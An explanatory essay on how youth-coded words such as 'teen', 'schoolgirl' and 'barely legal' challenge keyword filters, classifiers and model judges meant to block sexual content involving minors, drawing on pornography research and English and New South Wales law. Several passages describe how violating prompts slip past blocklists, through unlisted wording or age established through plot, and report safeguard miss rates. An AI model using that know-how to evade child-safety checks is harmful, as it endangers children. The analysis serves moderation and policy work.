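# Youth-coded words in text prompts and the limits of keyword filtering

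## Youth-coded words, blocklists and classifiers: the basics

Youth-coded language is wording that suggests youth without stating an age under 18. It includes school roles such as "schoolgirl", body descriptions such as "petite" and genre labels such as "barely legal". People use these words to ask chatbots, image generators and roleplay services for legal sexual content about adults, and some also use them to ask for sexual content about minors. A request for sexual content about a minor is a violating prompt, whatever words it uses. Services try to stop these prompts without stopping the rest.

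The word "freshman" is hard to filter because in American usage it can mean a first-year student at high school (usually 14 or 15 years old) or at college (usually 18 or 19). OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an example of a request that a model must refuse, for a sexual story about a high-school freshman and his maths teacher. The request contains no number, no "teen" and no description of a body, so a filter that looks for those things would miss it. A filter that blocks "freshman" would catch it, but would also block many stories about college students. A writer can also establish that a character is a child through setting and plot alone, without using a word that any blocklist would include.

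### The vocabulary

The words differ a good deal in how much they imply about age.

| Type | Example | What it implies about age | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated age | "19-year-old" | An exact age, if the number belongs to a person | Whether the rest of the description fits that age |
| Age-band word | "teen" | 13 to 19 | Which side of 18: five of the seven years fall below it |
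| School role | "schoolgirl", "student", "freshman" | A place in education; "schoolgirl", read literally, means a minor | "Student" runs from primary school to a doctorate, and a school uniform can be an adult's costume |
| Body description | "petite" | Nothing: it describes build or clothing size | Age altogether |
| Genre label | "barely legal" | Read literally, an adult who has only just become one | How young the person is meant to look |
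| Relationship role | teacher and student | A difference in authority, and often in age | The age of either person |

A stated age is not strictly youth-coded, but it belongs in the table because filters look for it and because it changes how readers interpret the words around it. "Petite" describes a small woman when it appears beside an age of 35, but a child when it appears beside a primary-school class. A stated age can also describe something other than a person. Players of the text game AI Dungeon complained that its filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop".

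### Whose age

People who argue about youth-coded words often conflate three questions: whether a character is a minor, whether an adult character is presented as childlike, and whether the person typing is a minor.

The written rules on a character's age are strict. OpenAI makes sexual content involving minors, real or fictional, the only category that its models must never produce. The ban holds even when the user supplies the text and asks only for a translation or summary, which the Model Spec allows for some other restricted material. Adult erotica falls under a separate, less strict rule, with exceptions for artistic and other fitting contexts. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* bars sexualising minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November, set the age threshold at 18, though legal definitions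 of a child are a separate matter.

Childlike presentation is different, because the character is undisputedly an adult. In adult age-play, for example, consenting adults roleplay with at least one pretending to be a different age. It is not clear whether a rule about "minors" applies to such a case. A service has to decide whether the pretended age or the real one counts, and a keyword filter cannot make that decision because the same words appear either way.

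Estimating a user's age requires a different kind of evidence. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* describes a tool that estimates whether a user is under 18 from how and when someone uses an account and how long the account has existed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company places anyone it estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, in a separate version of the product. Some adults have complained that ChatGPT took them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* tells adults in that position to verify their age. These errors concern the user's age, which doesn't determine whether a prompt is acceptable, since a verified adult can write a violating prompt and a sixteen-year-old can ask a proper question about contraception.

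Policy wording does not always distinguish the character's age from the user's. OpenAI's prohibitions on teens' use of its products include "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", a phrase that could describe the character, the user or both. Youth-coded words in a prompt can indicate a character's age or childlike presentation, but they are poor evidence of the user's age.

### From prompt to account review

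Suppose someone asks a service that permits erotica about adults for a love story with a sex scene between two nineteen-year-old college freshmen. The request should succeed, but it typically has to pass four checks.

An input filter checks the prompt before the main model produces anything. Operators can use several kinds of software at this stage, and Microsoft's *Default content safety policies* for its Azure OpenAI service combine trained filtering models with blocklists. An input filter could flag the freshmen story because of the word "freshman" and the number.

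If the prompt gets through, the model itself may refuse because developers have trained it to. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, distinguishes inner regulation, which shapes what a system will generate, from outer regulation, which screens a finished text before anyone else reads it. Inner regulation usually works by rewarding a model for responses close to those that human raters prefer. According to Veale, this training makes an unwanted output less probable, but a carefully built prompt can make it probable again.

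An output filter then checks what the model has produced. A request that names no ages can yield a story in which one of the characters turns out to be fifteen, and only a check on the story can find that. In image generation, filters rather than the model itself stop most forbidden sexual images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results for prompts that testers designed to produce forbidden images. In the larger part of the test for sexual content, the company's safeguards blocked the result for 89.1% of prompts to one of the two models, and that model produced an acceptable image for only 10.4%. For hateful content the proportions were nearly reversed. The sexual category covers far more than minors, so these numbers don't measure child safety in particular.

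The last check is on the account. Microsoft looks at how often and how severely a customer's prompts and outputs trigger its classifiers, and authorised employees may then assess the flagged material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who try to coax the company's models into fictional stories that place minors in sexual situations. OpenAI bans those accounts and, if apparent child sexual abuse material is involved, also reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports.

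An error does more harm at this stage than at the input filter. If the filter wrongly blocks our prompt about two freshmen, its author loses a story, but after a wrong decision about the account, the author can lose the account itself, although OpenAI offers an appeal. Human reviewers at OpenAI can correct only some of the mistakes, because they look at material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse and so never see violating prompts that the classifiers miss.

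### What each kind of filter works on

A blocklist is a list of words or word combinations whose presence triggers a block, a warning or a review. The software matches characters without interpreting their meaning. Veale describes WordFilter, a list that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts. It matches entries even inside longer words, so it blocks the place name Scunthorpe. A list that included "teen" and worked the same way would block "canteen" and "nineteen", which is an adult's age.

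Matching only whole words removes that problem but leaves a larger one. Nearly all youth-coded words have innocent uses as well as offensive ones. Veale calls such words "two-way", an idea taken from the comedian George Carlin. Adding entries to the list does not help much. Veale recounts that in 2016 the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through a Coca-Cola promotion to test its filter, and found that it blocked "igloo" and "taco", which are harmless alone but can be used as parts of an insult. People who know what is on a list can also evade it, so operators keep lists secret. Operators can also normalise text before matching, rewriting it into a standard form (lower case without accents, for instance). This catches some disguised words, but not a violating prompt written in ordinary words that are not on the list.

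A combination rule matches only text that contains two things, normally a youth word and a sexual word. It allows a question about a teen drama club, which a plain list might block. But it does not analyze grammar, so it cannot determine whether the two words concern the same person, and it matches a sex scene between a married couple who have a teenage son. It also matches a survivor's account of abuse or a sex-education question. OpenAI's Model Spec expressly allows both in non-graphic form, so a service that used the rule to enforce that policy would block content the policy permits.

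A text classifier is a model that scores text for a category such as sexual content involving minors. Its developers train it on many labelled examples, and it learns patterns across the whole passage, including word order and context. It may well learn that "college" before "freshman" lowers the score. What it learns depends on the examples, so if labellers marked every mention of a school as violating, the classifier will do the same. The operator chooses a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

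A language-model judge reads a text alongside a written policy and decides whether the text breaks it. It can take into account that both freshmen are nineteen, and it can give a reason that a person can check. Veale tried something close to this in 2023, asking ChatGPT to rate the offensiveness of a tweet for which Twitter had penalised an automated account. None of the words in the tweet was offensive in itself, but ChatGPT rated it 6 or 7 out of 10 and named the phrases it objected to. Veale tried only a handful of examples, all about general offensiveness, on a model now long out of date, so the test illustrates the method but does not measure how well it works.

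OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that run before image generation, while the card for Images 2.5 describes policy checks by a language model at that stage instead. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of this change. No method of checking prompts can supply information they leave out. If a request mentions a "student" and nothing else about age, the policy must specify whether to assume an adult, assume a minor or ask.

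### Counting the errors

A filter can block a permitted text (over-blocking, or a false positive) or let a violating text through (under-blocking, or a false negative). In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000 prompts, 20 of which violate its rules.

| | Violating | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 (over-blocking) | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 (under-blocking) | 931 | 935 |
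| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating prompts that the filter flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are violating, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are violating, here 2%. Although this filter catches 80% of violating prompts and passes 95% of permitted ones, about three in four of the prompts it flags are permitted.

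The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. If *r* is recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the share of permitted texts that the filter wrongly flags (5% here), then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same filter has a precision of 94% on a test set in which half the prompts are violating, but only about 3% on traffic in which 2 prompts in 1,000 are violating. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of texts it was measured on. Developers tend to build test sets with many violating examples because they would otherwise have too few to count.

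Recall depends on how hard the violations are to detect, but not directly on the base rate. The Images 2.0 test also used prompts designed to break the rules across all policy areas. In standard mode, the model produced 685 images that an automated grader judged to be violations. Checks on the prompt alone would have caught 77.2% of them, checks on the image 87.3%, and both together 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, which turns many bad requests into harmless pictures, the prompt checks caught only 47.8% of the remaining violations, presumably because these were less obvious.

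An operator can generally raise a classifier's recall by lowering its threshold or adding another check, but this also increases over-blocking. In a 2025 document on image generation with its GPT-4o model, OpenAI measured this trade-off using conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, the system produced violating content in 4.5% of cases and refused permitted requests in 5.9%. Adding the chat model's own refusals cut the first figure to 2.9% but raised the second to 14.4%. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report how many violating images the safeguards caught or missed but not how many permitted requests they refused, so outsiders can't tell from them how the later improvements affected over-blocking.

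## What the words refer to in adult pornography

How often a filter errs on a word such as "teen" depends on what people usually mean by it. Most of the evidence comes from pornography sites, where researchers can collect thousands of titles, tags and search terms. This evidence suggests that "teen" usually describes videos of young adults, and that a minority of the videos with that label present an adult as a child.

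### "Teen"

In ordinary use "teen" seldom has anything to do with sex, but the word is very common on pornography sites. *Sexual violence as a sexual script in mainstream online pornography* (Vera-Gray, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) examines what a first-time visitor saw on the three pornography sites that were then the most popular in the UK (Pornhub, XHamster and XVideos). For six months in 2017–18, the researchers' software recorded each site's landing page every hour. It never clicked on anything, so the sites had little chance to tailor the page to a particular user. The researchers then removed duplicates, titles in other languages and titles that described nothing, such as a performer's name alone. In the remaining 131,738 titles, "teen" was the most common word, with 10,149 occurrences (equal to 7.7% of the titles), and was more common than any description of a sex act or body part.

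A filter that blocked "teen" would therefore stop roughly one in thirteen of these titles. If the aim were to find minors, most of those blocks would probably be mistakes. In *Breaking Down Porn*, a report for New Zealand's official film censor, Talbot (2019) explains that "teen" on mainstream sites generally means adults who look relatively young, such as 18- or 19-year-olds. Talbot's team watched 196 of the 200 Pornhub videos that New Zealanders had viewed most over the previous year, leaving out duplicates and videos that were no longer available. Pornhub listed 56% of the 196 under "Teen", but none appeared to show anyone under 18.

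Only 19% of the titles in that sample indicated that someone was young or a teenager. So at least about two-thirds of the videos in the "Teen" category had titles that did not indicate this. Pornhub uses categories to help viewers find similar videos, and most videos belong to several, which may explain why the "Teen" category is so broad.

Shor (2018), in *Age, Aggression, and Pleasure in Popular Online Pornographic Videos*, also relied on labels. Shor's team sorted 172 popular Pornhub videos by the age of the female performer, using titles, categories, tags and performers' statements about themselves. They put 55 in a "teenager" group, meaning under 20, though Shor admits that it is often impossible to know whether a performer really is a teenager. Videos in this group were no more aggressive than the others, but their titles were more likely to suggest aggression. This suggests that uploaders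 exaggerate in titles to advertise their videos, and they may well exaggerate performers' youth too.

A stated age of 18 or 19 shows that "teen" means an adult, while a mention of middle school shows that it means a child. Without such a detail, a reader of a pornography site can still assume that the performer is supposed to be an adult, because the site is meant to show only adults. A reader can't assume this about a chatbot prompt, because the character exists only as someone describes her.

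Vera-Gray and colleagues thought "teen" was too ambiguous to indicate that someone was below the age of consent, and their keyword searches reflect that judgment.

| Search | Titles found | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| "teen" | 12,378 | Left them out as ambiguous |
| "young" | 4,224 | Left them out as ambiguous |
| "school (+girl)" | 773 | Counted 756 as coercive or exploitative |
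| "very young" | 26 | Counted all 26 as coercive or exploitative |

The figure for "teen" is higher here than in the word count, and the researchers do not explain why. Some of their searches matched parts of words, so the higher figure may include "teens" and "nineteen".

### "Schoolgirl"

The word "schoolgirl" ordinarily means a child, and it appears often in news reports, school histories and novels that contain nothing sexual. In adult pornography it refers to a woman in a costume. *Still Fashionably Laid?*, by Dirix and Kirkham, examines how one American website represents youth and treats dress as an important means of doing so. Phrases such as "dressed as" or "in a schoolgirl outfit" point to the costume meaning, as does a stated adult age.

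Vera-Gray and colleagues used much the same test. They counted a "schoolgirl" title as implying someone too young to consent unless it was explicitly a fantasy or the people involved were clearly over 18. Coders dropped only 17 of the 773 titles the search returned, about 2%, so hardly any titles gave enough context to tell whether "schoolgirl" meant an adult in costume or a child.

The result of such a count depends almost entirely on the default assumption about age. Under the researchers' rule, 98% of the titles that the search found were relevant. If a moderator instead assumed that everyone on an adult site was an adult unless the title said otherwise, nearly all the same titles would pass, and a keyword filter that had looked precise would look useless. A service faces the same choice when it receives a short prompt about a schoolgirl with no age in it, but there is more reason to read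 the word literally there, because it does not refer to an adult performer.

"Schoolgirl" is also much rarer than "teen". It appeared 475 times in the titles that the researchers classed as coercive or exploitative, while "teen" appeared more than 10,000 times in the whole collection. If users wrote prompts the way uploaders write titles, a service that blocked only "schoolgirl" would interfere with far less adult material than one that blocked "teen".

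### "Petite"

In pornography "petite" describes an adult performer's build, much as it does in a clothes shop, and implies no age.

"Petite" can add to an impression of youth when a text also mentions a classroom or a parent's bedtime rules, although those details would create that impression without it. A filter that blocked the word in any sexual text would mainly stop descriptions of small adults.

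That last judgement is based on the word's meaning, not a count. Vera-Gray and colleagues did not include "petite" among the keywords they took to imply youth, and they did not report how often it appears. How often it accompanies a childlike presentation is an open question.

### "Barely legal"

As a genre label in adult pornography, "barely legal" means that the performer has only just turned 18. Elsewhere, the phrase describes anything only just within the law, such as a tax scheme or a modified car.

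The label "legal" states that the performer is an adult, and does so more strongly than "teen". But it also advertises the performer's closeness to childhood. Uploaders could apply it to any adult performer, yet they don't use it for forty-year-olds. It attracts viewers because the performer was a minor until recently.

At least one research definition uses the second reading. *The effects of exposure to virtual child pornography on viewer cognitions*, which reports a laboratory experiment on viewers' reactions, defines "barely legal" pornography as explicit depictions of females "who appear to be minors". This definition is based on appearance, while the label refers to legal age. Both can apply to the same person, because nobody can reliably tell an 18-year-old from a 17-year-old by looking, and an adult who looks her age can still look like a minor to many viewers.

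Adding "she is 18" to a prompt that contains the phrase does little to show which meaning is intended, since the phrase already implies that age. The rest of the description is more informative. A story about two people in their first week at university fits the literal sense. If the character is nominally 18 but everything else about her suggests a much younger child, the phrase is only a disclaimer.

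### What people search for

Titles show what uploaders think will attract viewers. Searches are closer to what viewers ask for, and so perhaps a little closer to prompts.

Walker, Makin and Morczek (2016), in *Finding Lolita*, used Google data on search trends and image searches to study interest in what they call youth-oriented pornography. They report that searches for three kinds increased significantly over about a decade: teenage, amateur and hentai-inspired (hentai is a Japanese style of pornographic animation). Interest varied with gender, age, income and place. This is limited evidence about youth, because amateur and animated pornography can feature people of any age. The study also compares populations rather than individuals, so a higher rate of searches in places with many young residents would not show that those residents are doing the searching.

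Age words are a common way of sorting pornography. Shor cites an analysis of internet searches by Ogas and Gaddam (2011), in which one in six sexual searches contained an age adjective, most often one related to teenagers. But Paasonen, in *'Old dirty pops and young hot chicks'*, points out that search terms for older women, such as "mature" and "stepmom", are also highly popular. Some people who type "teen" may simply be choosing from a range of age categories that extends well past middle age.

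In *Blurring the lines*, Gane, Watters and colleagues (2024) analysed over 27 million searches involving 149 tags on a popular legal pornography site. Five experts on the effects of pornography sorted the tags into overlapping genres (mainstream, incestuous, underage, aggressive and non-consensual) and rated each tag's risk. Tags with higher risk ratings tended to be searched for more often. Eleven of the twelve tags with the highest average risk ratings involved potential underage content, potential incestuous content, or both.

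That figure combines age with incest, so it is unclear how many of the eleven concerned youth. Talbot found that "step" and family themes appeared in 46% of popular titles, more than twice the share for "young or teen", so the family theme could account for a good part of the result. The experts were also rating tags, which are a poor guide to what a video contains. A "potential" underage tag may lead to a video of a 25-year-old or to child sexual exploitation material. Gane and colleagues write that there is "little doubt" that such material circulates openly on the site they studied.

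### Labels for adults, or adults presented as children

The genre is large, but people disagree about what its size means. Some think "teen" and similar words are mostly labels for adult performers, no more sinister than "blonde". Others think the words are part of an effort to present adults as children, and that the genre is popular because viewers want that.

Talbot's description of the "teen" category supports the first view, as does a 2014 comparison by Vannier, Currie and O'Sullivan of "teen" videos with videos of older women. As Shor summarises it, the sexual behaviour and the general script were remarkably similar in the two groups, as one would expect if the label did little more than sort performers by apparent age. But the older women had more control over what happened and played characters of higher professional status, so youth in these videos seems to mean having less power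 as well as looking younger.

The second view draws on how uploaders and studios present the performers. *A Content Analysis of Youth Sexualized Language and Imagery in Adult Film* (Robin, 2010) examined the packaging of adult films from 1995 to 2007. More than 20% of covers used language that sexualised people who might pass for minors, and more than 20% had images that did so. The images included braces, pigtails, school uniforms, cheerleading outfits and children's clothing. Children's clothing is hard to explain as a neutral label for an adult. But the language included "cute" and "sweet", which people say of adults of every age, so a count that treats those words as signs of childhood will be too high.

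Vera-Gray and colleagues accept that many "teen" videos will involve adults, but argue that much of the material still depends on the idea of someone under age. They point to titles that mention braces, pigtails or homework, which suggest the younger end of the teenage years. They do not say how many "teen" titles contain such details.

*Age is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Peters, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to measuring what these words refer to. The researchers examined 150 of the most popular "teen" videos on three pornography websites for cues in text, visual details, speech and behaviour that implied sex between an adult and a minor. They found 54.2% of the cues in 28 videos (18.7% of the sample), which had on average about five times as many cues each as the other 122. They conclude that only these 28 were clearly meant to portray a relationship between an adult and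 a minor, and that the rest had little or no such content.

On this evidence, both views are right about some of the videos, but the first is right about more. A service that used "teen" alone to find childlike presentation would have a precision of about 19% on the sample of Peters and colleagues. Roughly four in five of the videos it flagged would be ordinary adult pornography with a popular label. If the same 19% applied to the 10,149 "teen" titles in the Vera-Gray and colleagues dataset, about 1,900 would involve childlike presentation, or 1.4% of all the titles collected. This is a rough estimate because it applies a rate from one set of videos to the titles of another, but it gives an idea of how far the size of the genre can mislead about how common childlike presentation is.

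Recall is harder to estimate because Peters and colleagues sampled only "teen" videos. The study left out any video that presented an adult as a child under another label, so the 18.7% figure does not show how much childlike presentation a block on "teen" would miss.

The way these cues cluster suggests that one alone is weak evidence and several together are much stronger. Pigtails or a school bag may mean nothing, but a text that combines a school role, childish speech and a parent's rules probably describes a child or someone presented as one, whether or not it contains the word "teen".

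### What titles and searches leave out

None of these studies can establish how old a performer was. Vera-Gray and colleagues make claims only about what titles describe, and Talbot's finding that nobody appeared to be under 18 is a judgement by eye. Most of the videos in Talbot's sample (72%) were also professional productions, so the finding is weak evidence about amateur uploads. Age is hard to judge by eye in older teenagers, and a "teen" label doesn't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet, reports in *Taking Action to Help Older Teens* that sexual imagery of older teenagers appears on pornography sites, where it can be difficult to tell from legal adult content and is sometimes designed to blend in.

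The sites have changed as well. At the end of 2020, after a New York Times column about illegal videos on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for the site's owner. The company responded by deleting everything from unverified uploaders, which cut the library from 14 million videos to 4.7 million in two days. In *What content did Pornhub remove?*, Thompson later checked 218,000 videos from 2008 to 2018 and found that 56% were gone. Among the 2018 videos, the median view count was about two and a half times as high for the missing videos as for those that remained. This matters for the studies by Peters, Shor and Talbot, which all sampled popular videos from before the purge. A video's removal is not evidence that it involved minors, because the purge covered unverified uploads whatever they contained, and some performers complained that the company had deleted videos that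 complied with its rules.

Thompson's method also shows how easily a word count can lose important context. Before counting words, Thompson converted the titles to lower case and removed numbers and punctuation, a common form of normalisation, so a title containing "18 y.o." lost the number but kept the letters. This is harmless in a study of which words are common, but in a filter it would delete the stated age and leave the youth-coded words around it.

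Intent is even harder to infer from a search term. Saunders (2025), in *Big data on pornhub insights*, read 80 of the 455 posts in which Pornhub has published statistics about its users, and argues that such data lose their context and show correlations without explaining them. One post has a world map that lists "Japanese" as China's most viewed category without explaining why. Similarly, someone who searches for "teen" may want videos of 19-year-olds or may be hoping to find abuse material. Some of the people searching are teenagers themselves. Shor cites interviews in which adolescent boys and young men said they often looked for content with younger women and teenagers.

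Chatbot prompts differ from both video titles and searches. An uploader writes a title to promote an existing video, and a searcher uses a word or two to find something in a catalogue. Someone writing a prompt can take several paragraphs, give every character an age and a history, and ask for something that no catalogue contains. People who write erotica with a chatbot may carry over the vocabulary of pornography sites, in which case the adult sense of "teen" would be common in prompts too. Those who want sexual content about minors have a reason to avoid words they expect a filter to catch, so even a large count of youth-coded words could miss their prompts.

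## How laws and courts treat adults portrayed as children

A service that permits "legal adult content" has to decide which jurisdiction's law to apply. In England and Wales, possessing a realistic pornographic video of two people having sex has been a crime since 6 November 2026 if one of them is an adult pretending to be 15. In 2002, the United States Supreme Court struck down a ban on pornography featuring adults who look like minors. In New South Wales, a magistrate has convicted a novelist over a character whose stated age was 18.

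### The 2026 offence in England and Wales

The British government proposed the offence on 10 April 2026, as a late amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government's collection of papers on the legislation. Section 107 of the Act adds the offence to the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* as section 67H. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers choose when section 107 takes effect. On the day the offence took effect, IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reported that it does not apply in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

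The elements appear in the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on whether the April amendments respect the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone commits the offence by possessing or publishing an image if:

- the image is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that its maker produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal;
- it portrays, in an explicit and realistic way, a person engaged in sexual activity with another person;
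- a reasonable person would think that the people in it are real; and
- a reasonable person would think that at least one of them is under 16 or pretending to be.

A court decides the last point by asking what a reasonable person would think after looking at the image and considering "any sound or information associated with the image". Neither the performer's true age nor the maker's intent decides it.

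Associated information presumably includes titles, captions and tags, so the labels that pornography sites use can become evidence. On its own, a video of a woman in her twenties might give no indication of age. If a site publishes it under a title that gives her age as 14, a reasonable person could well conclude that she is pretending to be 14. The title counts against a publisher only if they published it with the video, and against a possessor only if they have the title too, so the same video can be illegal for one person and legal for another.

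The word "teen" would rarely be enough by itself to bring content under the clause. Only three of the seven ages it covers are below 16, and most viewers of a pornography site take it to mean a young adult. "Barely legal" would not be enough either, because it literally means that the performer is 18. Radio Royal carried a Sky News report under the headline *ban on step incest porn and barely legal content in government climbdown*, which overstates what the clause covers.

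The offence requires sexual activity between at least two people, so images of one adult alone fall outside it, whatever their titles. So do drawings and cartoons, because they do not look like real people, although the Crown Prosecution Service lists a separate offence, dating from 2009, of possessing certain non-photographic images of children. The law firm PCB Byrne explains in *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) that computer-generated images can qualify if a reasonable person would think they show real people, so a photorealistic picture from an image generator is treated like a photograph.

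### Pretence that does not count

In the statutory wording quoted by Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026), section 67H excludes pretence if it is "fanciful" that the person is really under 16 "in the way pretended". Whether the exclusion applies depends on the age the performer is pretending to be, because a small 19-year-old might plausibly be 15 but not a baby.

The Home Office gives the example of an adult who dresses in a nappy and pretends to be a baby. The offence does not cover a pornographic image of this because, officials say, the behaviour is legal in real life and, in their view, is about regression and humiliation, "not the sexualisation of children".

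School uniform gets similar treatment. The Home Office writes that the offence is not intended to cover someone who is "clearly an adult" when the uniform is the only marker of childhood. This would protect much of the "schoolgirl" genre, but only if the performer looks like an adult and nothing else suggests a child. If the material also includes a classroom, childish speech and a title that mentions Year 9 (ages 13 and 14), the uniform is no longer the only marker. The statement on uniforms also has less legal force than the exclusion for fanciful pretence, because it appears in the memorandum and not in the statute. A court could consider it but would not have to follow it.

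Oddly, the exclusion means that the younger an adult pretends to be, the less likely the image is to fall within the offence. The offence covers an adult who convincingly pretends to be 15 but not one who pretends to be two. This suits the aim of removing videos that a viewer could mistake for abuse, and the Home Office says it wants to criminalise images that "mimic" child sexual abuse material. It is less suited to stopping people from eroticising childhood, because the pretended toddler is more childlike than the pretended 15-year-old.

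The upper age limit of 16 is also inconsistent with the limits in related offences. Officials chose it because 16 is the age of consent, and they defend the offence partly on the ground that it covers only portrayals of sex that would be illegal if real. But English law on indecent photographs of real children uses 18, so a pornographic photograph of an actual 17-year-old is illegal, while one of a 25-year-old pretending to be 17 is outside section 67H. Another offence in the same Act covers realistic images of penetrative sex between step-relatives or foster relatives if one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 18. An adult playing a 17-year-old can therefore legally appear in such a scene with someone playing a neighbour, but not with someone playing a stepfather.

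In the UK government's press release *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, ministers announced that pornography depicting "adults roleplaying as children" would become a crime. An ordinary reader would take that phrase to include an adult wearing a nappy, an adult pretending to be 17 and perhaps a written roleplay between two adults, none of which section 67H covers. A service that based its policy on the press release would block a lot of legal material.

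### Defences, penalties and the duties of platforms

A defendant can escape conviction by proving one of several things:

- They had a legitimate reason for possessing or publishing the image.
- They had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was.
- Someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time (possession only).
- They took part in the act themselves, nobody suffered non-consensual harm and nobody in the image was really under 16. A participant who publishes the image can use this defence only if it went to nobody except the other participants.

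The last defence covers couples who film their own adult age-play. The Home Office reasons that the harm at issue is the spread of this material through mainstream pornography, not private possession of one's own image. The defence does not cover a couple who upload the same film to a public site.

The defendant has to prove a defence on the balance of probabilities, rather than raise it for the prosecution to disprove. The Home Office justifies this by referring to an earlier memorandum on the offence of pornography between relatives. A prosecutor also needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which should keep out some marginal cases.

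The maximum sentence is three years in prison for possession and five for publication. Possessing the other kinds of pornography the Act bans, which depict strangulation or sex between relatives, carries at most two years. Sending an image to one person counts as publication. Old files count too, because possession continues as long as someone keeps the image. According to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026), the Ministry of Justice published its guidance on 16 October, giving people three weeks to delete what they had.

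Parliament made the offence a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act 2023, so services covered by the Act will have to look for the images and remove them without waiting for a complaint. UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report, says that this duty will take effect once Ofcom, the regulator, has updated its codes, and that Ofcom plans to consult in the first half of 2027. The same report quotes a detective, Sarah Turner of West Mercia Police, who expects the new rules to be hard to monitor. She pointed out that "teen" is a popular search term and that demand for such content blurs the boundaries.

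The Act lets ministers create a defence for authorised people who check whether software can produce prohibited material, and it lists the offences the defence can cover. Section 67H is not on the list, though ministers can add it. Until they do, a developer whose image generator produces an image covered by that section during testing would have to rely on having a "legitimate reason".

### The government's evidence of harm

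The Home Office needed to show that the offence serves a legitimate aim, and its reasons vary in strength. It says the images "could normalise" sex with children, could make an abuser's methods look acceptable (telling a child to keep the relationship secret, for example), and could leave children who watch them less likely to recognise or report abuse. It also states an "understanding" that such content can be a gateway to illegal material. It says there is evidence that watching real abuse material can lead to contact offences, but that is a different kind of material. The Home Office admits that "there is limited evidence, but it is possible" that pornography with adults pretending to be children leads directly to abuse.

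Clinical experience gives the gateway claim some support. UA.News reports that Vicky Young of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that runs a helpline for people worried about their sexual thoughts or behaviour, supported the ban. She said thousands of callers had described extreme pornography as part of their path to illegal images of children. But the callers are people who already have a problem, not those who watched the same pornography and went no further, so their accounts cannot show how much viewing it raises the risk. "Extreme pornography" also covers more than pornography in which adults pretend to be under 16.

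Besides the prevention of crime, the government relied on the protection of morals, where the European Court of Human Rights gives states wide discretion, and on a public interest in "reinforcing the message" that sex with a child under 16 is illegal. Whether this is convincing despite the thin evidence depends on whether one thinks that the criminal law should require proof of harm, or that Parliament may act on a reasonable fear or a moral judgement about what the images celebrate. Wells's *UK government to ban porn depicting strangulation and incest from November* quotes justice minister Alex Davies-Jones as saying that the law was not about "criminalising harmless sexual preferences". That statement leaves open how to distinguish harmless preferences from harmful ones.

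### Written material in English law

Section 67H covers images, so it does not apply to a story, a roleplay chat or a text prompt. A prompt might still matter as evidence. If a user keeps the prompt with the realistic image it produced, a court could treat the wording as information associated with the image. The offence is too new for there to be case law on this.

English law restricts some sexual writing about children, even though no statute there defines it as child abuse material. The Crown Prosecution Service lists an offence of possessing advice or guidance about abusing children, and the 2026 Act extends this offence to instructions for producing abuse images with AI. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 is broader and covers text as well as pictures that tend to "deprave and corrupt" their likely audience. In *R v GS* (2012) the Court of Appeal held that sending obscene text to one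 other person in an internet chat can count as publication.

Baroness Bertin, the Conservative peer who led the government's review of pornography, tried to go further. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduces her amendment 290, which she moved in the House of Lords in 2025. One part would have extended the law on indecent photographs of children to anyone who "appears to be or is implied to be a child". A court could have considered the description of the image, accompanying sounds, narrative and overall context. The other part would have criminalised producing or distributing written, visual or audio material that "glorifies, advocates or counsels" illegal sexual activity with someone under 18 or a family member. In her explanatory statement, she mentioned text on internet forums and pornography websites.

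Neither part became law in that form. The government instead introduced its own offence, which covers only images and has a lower age limit, and Bertin welcomed it. The UK government's factsheet on the final Act lists no general offence for written material. Had the amendment passed, courts would have had to decide when a story "glorifies" what it describes. A novel narrated by an abuser might glorify abuse in the narrator's voice while condemning him through its plot, and its individual words would be much the same as those in a novel that approved of him.

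### The Mastrosa case in New South Wales

Lauren Mastrosa, a Sydney author who published as Tori Woods, wrote *Daddy's Little Toy*, an erotic novel in which an 18-year-old woman roleplays as a toddler with an older man. Police arrested her in March 2025 after readers of advance copies complained. She faced charges of possessing, producing and disseminating child abuse material.

In New South Wales, child abuse material can consist entirely of words. The state's Crimes Act 1900 covers material that depicts or describes, in a sexual context, someone who "is, appears to be or is implied to be" a child. The material must also be offensive to reasonable people in all the circumstances, which a court decides by considering matters such as generally accepted standards of decency and any literary merit. Bertin wanted to add the phrase "appears to be or is implied to be" to English law.

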